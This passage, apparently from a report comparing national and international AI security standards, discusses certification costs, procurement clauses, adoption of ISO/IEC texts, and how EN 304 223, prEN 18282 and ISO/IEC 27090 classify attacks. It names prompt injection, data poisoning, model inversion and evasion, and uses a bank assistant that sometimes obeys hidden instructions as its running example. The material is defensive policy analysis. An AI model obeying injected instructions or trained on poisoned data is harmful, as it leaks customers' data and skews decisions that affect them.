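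Even a fixed version isn't entirely stable. Rakhmetov points out that new documents in the search index can lead to behaviour that testers never saw in the laboratory, and the bank can add a brochure at any time without changing the model. Los concluded that researchers still need to determine how long an evaluation of a model's output remains valid, and none of the schemes in the table offers a method for that.

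As a workable compromise, a certificate could stay valid after a model update if the supplier repeats a fixed set of tests and publishes the results. The system would need a new independent check only when it gains access to new data or tools, such as a payment tool.

### Who pays the assessor

The organisation that wants the certificate usually pays for it. CNITSEC charges 36,000 yuan (about $5,000) for its lowest level, made up of 21,000 for the audit and 15,000 in fees for three years. Companies charge 15,000 to 80,000 yuan to help with a single generative AI filing under China's filing regime, according to China Briefing.

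This creates a conflict of interest. An assessor who fails too many clients may lose business to a more lenient competitor, and the people who rely on the certificate, such as the bank's customers, have no say in the choice of assessor. Self-assessment doesn't solve the problem, because the applicant is then the assessor.

CNITSEC's rules remove part of the conflict of interest. The fee is fixed, the applicant pays it before the evaluation starts, and applicants can't get the same qualification from a cheaper issuer. But CNITSEC lists consulting and development services among its functions, and it assesses the qualifications of the security professionals whom applicants must employ. A dissatisfied applicant has to appeal to CNITSEC's own supervision department. A state monopoly prevents assessors from competing by being lenient, but it also leaves no other assessor's judgements to compare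 with CNITSEC's.

Customers or regulators could pay instead. That would give assessors a better reason to look for faults, but regulators would need public money, and many small customers would have to organise. The bank's simplest improvement is to choose and pay its own testers for the assistant, and to use the supplier's certificates only to decide what to test first.

### How voluntary standards become compulsory

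A buyer can turn a voluntary standard into a condition of sale by writing it into a contract. Alabama has adopted NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework as one of its statewide security frameworks, according to the policy page of its technology office, Alabama OIT. The AI Standards Hub presents EN 304 223 as a baseline that organisations can use in procurement and supplier requirements. Chinese state-owned companies may also write the draft grading standard into their contracts.

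Supporters see requirements in public tenders as a fast way to raise security. A ministry can change its tender documents in weeks, while a law takes years, and suppliers tend to offer the improved product to their other customers. A school and a power station can also set different requirements.

The objection is that a contract can apply a document in ways its drafters never intended. Guidance often contains advice that suits only some organisations. If a buyer simply demands "compliance", a small supplier may spend its budget on paperwork for controls it doesn't need, while a large one may hire a consultant to fill in the forms. Los asked whether AI certification in Russia would be voluntary or "voluntary-compulsory", an ironic Russian expression for something people can refuse only in theory.

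Russia may soon regulate more than procurement. From 1 March 2027 it will register "sovereign" models, which developers must build entirely in the country, and "national" ones, which may include open-source parts. Both must keep their data in Russia. The digital ministry wants to make registered models compulsory, with some exceptions, in education, healthcare, public administration and critical infrastructure. Large companies object that free open models are sometimes better. The ministry has proposed letting organisations that use a sovereign model also run an open foreign one alongside it, but the government has not yet decided.

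SecurityLab reported in August that a model will also have to pass a test on traditional values to get either status. None of these conditions concerns resistance to attack. A hospital could be required to buy a registered model and still need to have it tested to find out whether a stranger can make it reveal a patient's file.

A buyer can avoid some of these problems by writing specific terms into the contract. The bank's contract could require an independent tester of the bank's choice to attack each new version within two weeks of release, require Larch to hand over the full report, and let the bank switch back to the previous version if the new one does worse. A clause that says only "The supplier must comply with EN 304 223" would leave most of these details open.

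## How national standards relate to international ones

Suppose Larch, the supplier of the bank's model, also wants to sell it in India, Russia and Estonia, preferably without paying for a full assessment in each country. The more closely the national standards match, the more of one assessment it can reuse. Where they match, it is usually because of an international text.

### Copying, changing and exporting a text

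ISO and IEC distinguish identical adoption from modified adoption. In an identical adoption, a national body publishes the international text with at most small editorial changes. In a modified adoption, it also changes the technical content and must mark and explain those changes.

India adopts international AI standards. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Program of Work* (2026) lists 32 published standards from the country's AI committee, all with ISO or ISO/IEC numbers. For example, the Indian edition of ISO/IEC 42001 is IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023. The list marks 22 of the 32 as "Identical under single numbering", and the other ten have no mark but follow the same numbering pattern. In May 2026 the committee was not preparing any text of its own.

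Larch can reuse evidence it has collected for an ISO/IEC standard, because the Indian standard has the same wording. The Indian standards therefore also have the same gaps as the international ones. The 32 standards cover terminology, data quality, bias and the robustness of neural networks, among other topics, but none is a catalogue of attacks. The Indian committee mirrors SC 42, while a different committee, SC 27, is responsible for work on security threats.

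ISO/IEC 5338:2023, which is on the Indian list, describes the life cycle processes of an AI system. Russia also adopted it, as GOST R 71539-2024, in force since 1 January 2025. The full Russian title gives the ISO/IEC number in brackets after the national number, which in Russian practice indicates a modified adoption. An identical adoption includes the international number in its name, as in GOST R ISO/IEC 42001-2024.

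One change visible in the catalogue is that the Russian text refers to GOST R 71476-2024 for AI concepts, while the original refers to ISO/IEC's own vocabulary. This makes little difference today, since the Russian vocabulary is based on the ISO/IEC one. But if ISO and IEC revised their vocabulary and Russia took three years to follow, the two life-cycle standards would rely on different definitions in the meantime, even if neither standard had itself been revised.

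The words "with modifications" in the catalogue entry's summary refer to two older standards, on software and on systems, that ISO/IEC 5338 was developed from, not to the Russian changes. To find all of those changes, Larch would have to compare the Russian text with ISO/IEC 5338.

An international standard can also begin as a national document. The UK government wrote a voluntary AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, which ETSI turned into a European standard. The Code was already partly international. In *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, a post from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, Hall traces it to guidelines that the NCSC and its American counterpart, CISA, wrote together and that cyber agencies in other countries endorsed.

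| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The UK publishes its Code |
| April 2025 | ETSI publishes a technical specification based on it, TS 104 223 |
| September to December 2025 | National bodies comment and vote on a draft European standard |
| 8 December 2025 | ETSI adopts EN 304 223 |
| 31 December 2025 | The Estonian edition comes into force |
| 6 January 2026 | Slovenia publishes its edition |

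The whole process took less than a year. The British Standards Institution is still part of the European system even though the UK has left the EU, so the text also now has a higher status in Britain than it had originally.

The ETSI standard kept some traces of its origin. When ETSI explains why end-users have their own category, it refers to what "the voluntary Code" expects of developers without saying which code. The standard defines "affected entities", the people and machines that an AI system may affect even though they do not use it, as those "not directly affected" by it, which is at best confusing. National bodies may not alter a European standard, so the version Slovenia published has the same oddities.

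### What EN 304 223 requires

The standard has 13 principles in five phases, from design to retirement. The right-hand column applies one provision from each phase to the bank.

| Phase | Principles | What it could mean for the loan assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Awareness of threats; 2. Design for security; 3. Threats and risks; 4. Human responsibility | If the model also accepts pictures and the bank only needs text, the developer has to manage the extra risk |
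| Secure development | 5. Assets; 6. Infrastructure; 7. Supply chain; 8. Documentation; 9. Testing | The bank repeats the evaluations of Larch's model before using it |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communication with users | The bank tells customers how the assistant is likely to fail |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Updates; 12. Monitoring | Larch supplies security updates, and the bank passes them on |
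| Secure end of life | 13. Disposal | If the bank hands its adapter to a sister company, it involves whoever controls the data |

Developers, system operators and data custodians have most of the duties, including keeping the inventory of assets. One organisation can hold several of these roles. End-users and affected entities are included mainly so that they are informed and protected, though end-users also have to guard any sensitive data they can access.

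Information has to travel down this chain. If Larch can't stop its model from sometimes obeying hidden instructions, it must inform the bank, which must then inform its customers. Larch should also share its test results. With the warning and the results, the bank can aim its own tests at the known weakness.

In ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall", and the other 23 only recommend. Two of those 23 recommend using independent security testers and treating a major update as a new model that needs fresh tests. Both would make a large difference to a rented model that changes every few weeks, but Larch could skip them and still conform.

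The standard covers attacks only briefly. It lists data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference as attacks for organisations to consider when they model threats. It mentions indirect prompt injection in the introduction but doesn't define it. For more detail, it cites other publications, including the 2023 edition of NIST's guide to attacks, which lacks the index of identifiers. A further report, TR 104 159, is to apply the principles to generative AI. According to ETSI, it will cover deepfakes, misinformation and copyright as well as confidentiality.

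### Article 15 of the AI Act

EN 304 223 was not written for the AI Act, whose Article 15 has its own list. High-risk systems must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, output or performance. The fifth paragraph calls for measures, where appropriate, against:

- data poisoning, the manipulation of training data;
- model poisoning, the manipulation of pre-trained components;
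- adversarial examples or model evasion, inputs designed to make the model err;
- confidentiality attacks;
- model flaws.

The list has four kinds of attack and, as its last item, one kind of vulnerability, the model flaw. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18282 intended to support this paragraph, defines a model flaw as a weakness in a model's design, configuration or implementation, and notes that it exists whether or not anyone attacks.

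The five items the law names do not include prompt injection, although it is the attack most likely to trouble the bank. The drafters added it, defining its direct and indirect forms, and gave threats to generative models their own clause. That clause takes up about a page, while the five items take up some eleven pages.

Under the draft, a provider first describes the system's circumstances and assets, and then identifies vulnerabilities, threats and risks. For each of the five items there are five kinds of measure: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. Suppose the bank has turned its assistant into a high-risk system that estimates who can repay a loan, and a fraudster tries to slip false repayment records into the training data. The bank could:

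- prevent this by limiting who can add records;
- detect it by looking for groups of records that don't fit the rest;
- respond by taking the model out of use;
- resolve it by deleting the records and training again;
- control the damage by having an employee approve every large loan.

The provider then tests the system. The draft has separate clauses on poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality, red teams, acceptance criteria and what testers assume an attacker knows. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify the choice in its documentation. This is sensible because good techniques are often lacking, but assessors may disagree about what counts as an adequate justification.

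Ordinary cybersecurity is outside the scope of prEN 18282. The bank's account tool revealed the private balances of joint account holders because of an ordinary programming error, so a provider could follow the whole standard and never find it.

The CEN-CENELEC standard is still a draft at the beginning of December 2026. It went out for comment on 7 May, more than eight months behind schedule. Serbia isn't in the EU, but ISS's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), an entry in the Serbian standards catalogue, shows an identical national draft whose enquiry opened the same day. In Lithuania, people could comment until 14 July.

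The standard is forecast to be published on 12 January 2027. Officials must then review the text against the Act before they cite it and it gives a presumption of conformity, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The duties for listed high-risk uses begin on 2 December 2027, so the review and the companies' preparations have to fit into less than eleven months. A companion standard on quality management, EN 18286, has been in force since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*.

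### ISO/IEC 27090

The international counterpart is ISO/IEC 27090, *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems*, published on 14 October 2026. It is written for organisations of any size that develop or use AI, and gives guidance on threats specific to AI.

The fullest public description of ISO/IEC 27090 is a consultancy's page at ISO27001security. The standard covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, membership inference, model inversion, model stealing, prompt injection and output injection. It has about a page on each, covering how the attack works, what it could lead to, and how to detect and mitigate it. One annex maps the attacks to assets and life cycle stages. Another covers federated learning, which doesn't fit the diagram in the Japanese guide.

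The consultancy criticises the standard for largely ignoring accidents, design flaws and insiders. It also points out that the standard covers threats that concern the owner of an AI system, so it leaves out harm to outsiders, such as when criminals use a chatbot to learn new techniques. NIST's guide and the Japanese guide also leave out accidents.

CEN and CENELEC took some definitions in prEN 18282 from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090 and changed them slightly. Now that ISO/IEC 27090 is final, they should check that the definitions in the two documents are still consistent.

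### The documents side by side

Four rows each show one document: NIST AI 100-2 for the United States, version 3.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework for China, the Bank of Russia's recommendations for Russia, and the guide by Kiribuchi and colleagues for Japan.

| Document | Scope | Order of attacks | Assets named | Treatment of risk | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | AI systems that someone will deploy | None, only examples | No fixed list; organisations make their own | Each organisation follows its own tolerance | Voluntary |
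| prEN 18282 | High-risk systems under EU law; others may use it | The five items in Article 15, then generative AI | List in a binding annex | Probability and severity | None yet; voluntary once published |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Threats specific to AI | By type of attack | Annex links attacks to assets | Describes consequences | Guidance |
| United States | Attacks that exploit machine learning | By the attacker's goal | No inventory | Leaves acceptable risk to the organisation | Guidance |
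| China | Security, safety and effects on society | By where the harm starts | No inventory | Five grades | Guidance |
| Russia | AI in financial firms | Threats linked to methods, and a sequence of steps | Data, model, code, documentation, queries, conclusions | Firms rate their own risks | Recommendations |
| Japan | Known attacks on AI systems | By mechanism and point of entry | Parts of a typical system, in a diagram | Links attacks to eleven impacts, without grades | Guidance |

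The last column is the most uniform, since none of these documents binds a company by itself.

The attack lists also overlap considerably. All the documents that discuss attacks in detail include poisoning, evasion and the theft of models or data. A tester who can carry out these attacks to meet one country's standard has most of the skills needed for the others.

### Differences of wording

Much of the remaining disagreement is about names and can be handled with a mapping, a table that matches one document's terms with another's.

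| What it means | NIST | prEN 18282 | EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone copies a model by querying it | Model extraction | Model theft | No term; "reverse engineer" |
| Someone recovers training data from the answers | Privacy attack | Confidentiality attack | Model inversion |
| Someone alters an input to cause an error | Evasion | Model evasion | Adversarial attack |
| Any single protection | Control | Measure | Control or mitigation |

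The two meanings of "control" in the bottom row could cause misunderstandings. NIST counts limiting who can upload brochures as a control. In prEN 18282, a control only limits the consequences of an attack, so the same rule would count as prevention. If the bank told a European assessor that it had "six controls against prompt injection", the assessor might expect six ways of containing the damage.

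Other pairs of terms only partly match. ETSI treats data poisoning as a type of adversarial attack, whereas CEN-CENELEC's draft covers the two in separate clauses. A useful mapping therefore has to record whether a term is broader or narrower than its counterpart.

For example, EN 304 223 defines data poisoning as putting malicious data into training datasets. The definition in prEN 18282 also covers data that a system retrieves while in use, much as the Chinese framework does. If Larch tests for data poisoning under the first definition and reports finding nothing, it may not have checked the bank's document store. The bank can learn of this gap from the mapping, but somebody still has to run the missing test.

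### Differences of purpose

A mapping doesn't help where two documents are meant to prevent different things. If Larch gave a complete file of evidence for EN 304 223 to an assessor using China's draft grading standard, the file would help with the cyber systems domain but leave much of the other four domains unaddressed, including cognitive and ethical harm. The strictest-level rule makes this worse for Larch, because one major ethical risk would raise the grade of the whole application even if it resisted attacks well.

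Europeans also consider such harms. CEN-CENELEC's introduction to prEN 18282 mentions harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, and leaves human oversight and data governance to other documents. Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, from Luxembourg, lists separate drafts on risk management, logging, transparency and human oversight. Part of the contrast with China is therefore that Europeans divide among several standards what TC260 puts into one.

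The remaining disagreement is about values. The Chinese question bank for generative AI tests whether a model's answers are politically acceptable, which prEN 18282 does not aim to do. Russia's planned test on traditional values is similar. Larch could pass both tests only by changing what its model says, and a model adjusted for one country might be unwelcome in another.

In information security, ISO and IEC associate risk with harm to an organisation, while the EU's AI Act is concerned mainly with harm to people. If an attacker tampered with a bank's model so that it refused loans to creditworthy applicants from one district, the applicants would suffer badly, but the bank might lose little business. The draft standard prEN 18282 takes its general definition of risk from the Act, but its note on cybersecurity risk follows ISO/IEC in focusing on the organisation. An assessor who relied only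 on the note could rate the attack on the loan model far too low.

### The case for harmonising

Supporters of common standards mostly argue that they would reduce costs. Hall expects EN 304 223 to make audit evidence easier to produce. Scott Cadzow, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for the standard, calls it a step towards a "common, rigorous foundation" for securing AI.

Suppose a company sells an AI system in five countries, and each requires 40 checks, 30 of which are the same everywhere. If every country insists on its own assessment, the company pays for 200 checks. If the countries accept one another's results for the 30 shared checks, it pays for 30 + 5 × 10 = 80.

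Sharing a standard avoids repeat testing only if countries accept each other's results. India and Estonia could publish the same standard, and their regulators could still refuse each other's test reports. For ordinary IT products, countries that use the Common Criteria solved this with a separate agreement to recognise certificates up to a certain level. AI would need a similar agreement, and before that a test method that gives the same result in different laboratories.

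Common terms would also make incidents easier to compare. If a flaw in one popular model led to four leaks in each of three countries, each agency might see no pattern in its own four reports, but the pattern would be easy to see in twelve reports under the same heading. Agencies would only need a shared list of attacks for this, not identical standards, and they could start from NIST's identifiers or the annex of ISO/IEC 27090.

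### The case against

The most common complaint about international standards is that they take too long to develop. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090* describes ISO's process as tedious and risky, and attributes this to the effort of getting everyone involved to agree. Work on the standard began in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and took four years. In the last two of those years, TC260 published three versions of its framework.

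An international text can move faster. EN 304 223 went from specification to standard in eight months, partly because the British had already written most of it. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced a temporary exception for AI that lets the two bodies skip the formal vote and leave comments for the next version if the comment stage ends with a positive result. The Lithuanian catalogue still lists a formal vote as the next stage for prEN 18282, so it isn't clear that the exception will apply to it. If it does, a national body could point out a serious weakness in the summer, and the standard could still be published in January without a fix.

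Governments also have national security reasons to keep their own rules. Rivals can learn from a detailed shared standard which attacks a country tests for, and a country that relies on foreign documents depends on foreign timetables. Russia's planned register of domestically built models and TC260's warning about export controls reflect a similar concern about dependence. These concerns matter a great deal for a ministry's classified systems but much less for a bank's loan assistant, where attackers and defenders can both read NIST's guide.

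The argument from values is harder to answer. CEN and CENELEC justified their exception partly by saying they wanted the standards to "fully meet European needs", which implies that an international text might not. Another question is who decides what those needs are. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about the transparency of the work on AI standards and the range of experts in the committee, JTC 21. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, has taken up the matter with the European Commission.

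That dispute concerns European standards, but the objection is stronger for international ones. A citizen who dislikes a national rule can complain to a member of parliament, and an EU citizen can evidently complain to the Ombudswoman, but it is much less clear where to complain about a rule from a joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC. This is a good reason to keep judgements about fairness, politics and acceptable harm out of international security standards, but it does little to justify having seven different descriptions of data poisoning.
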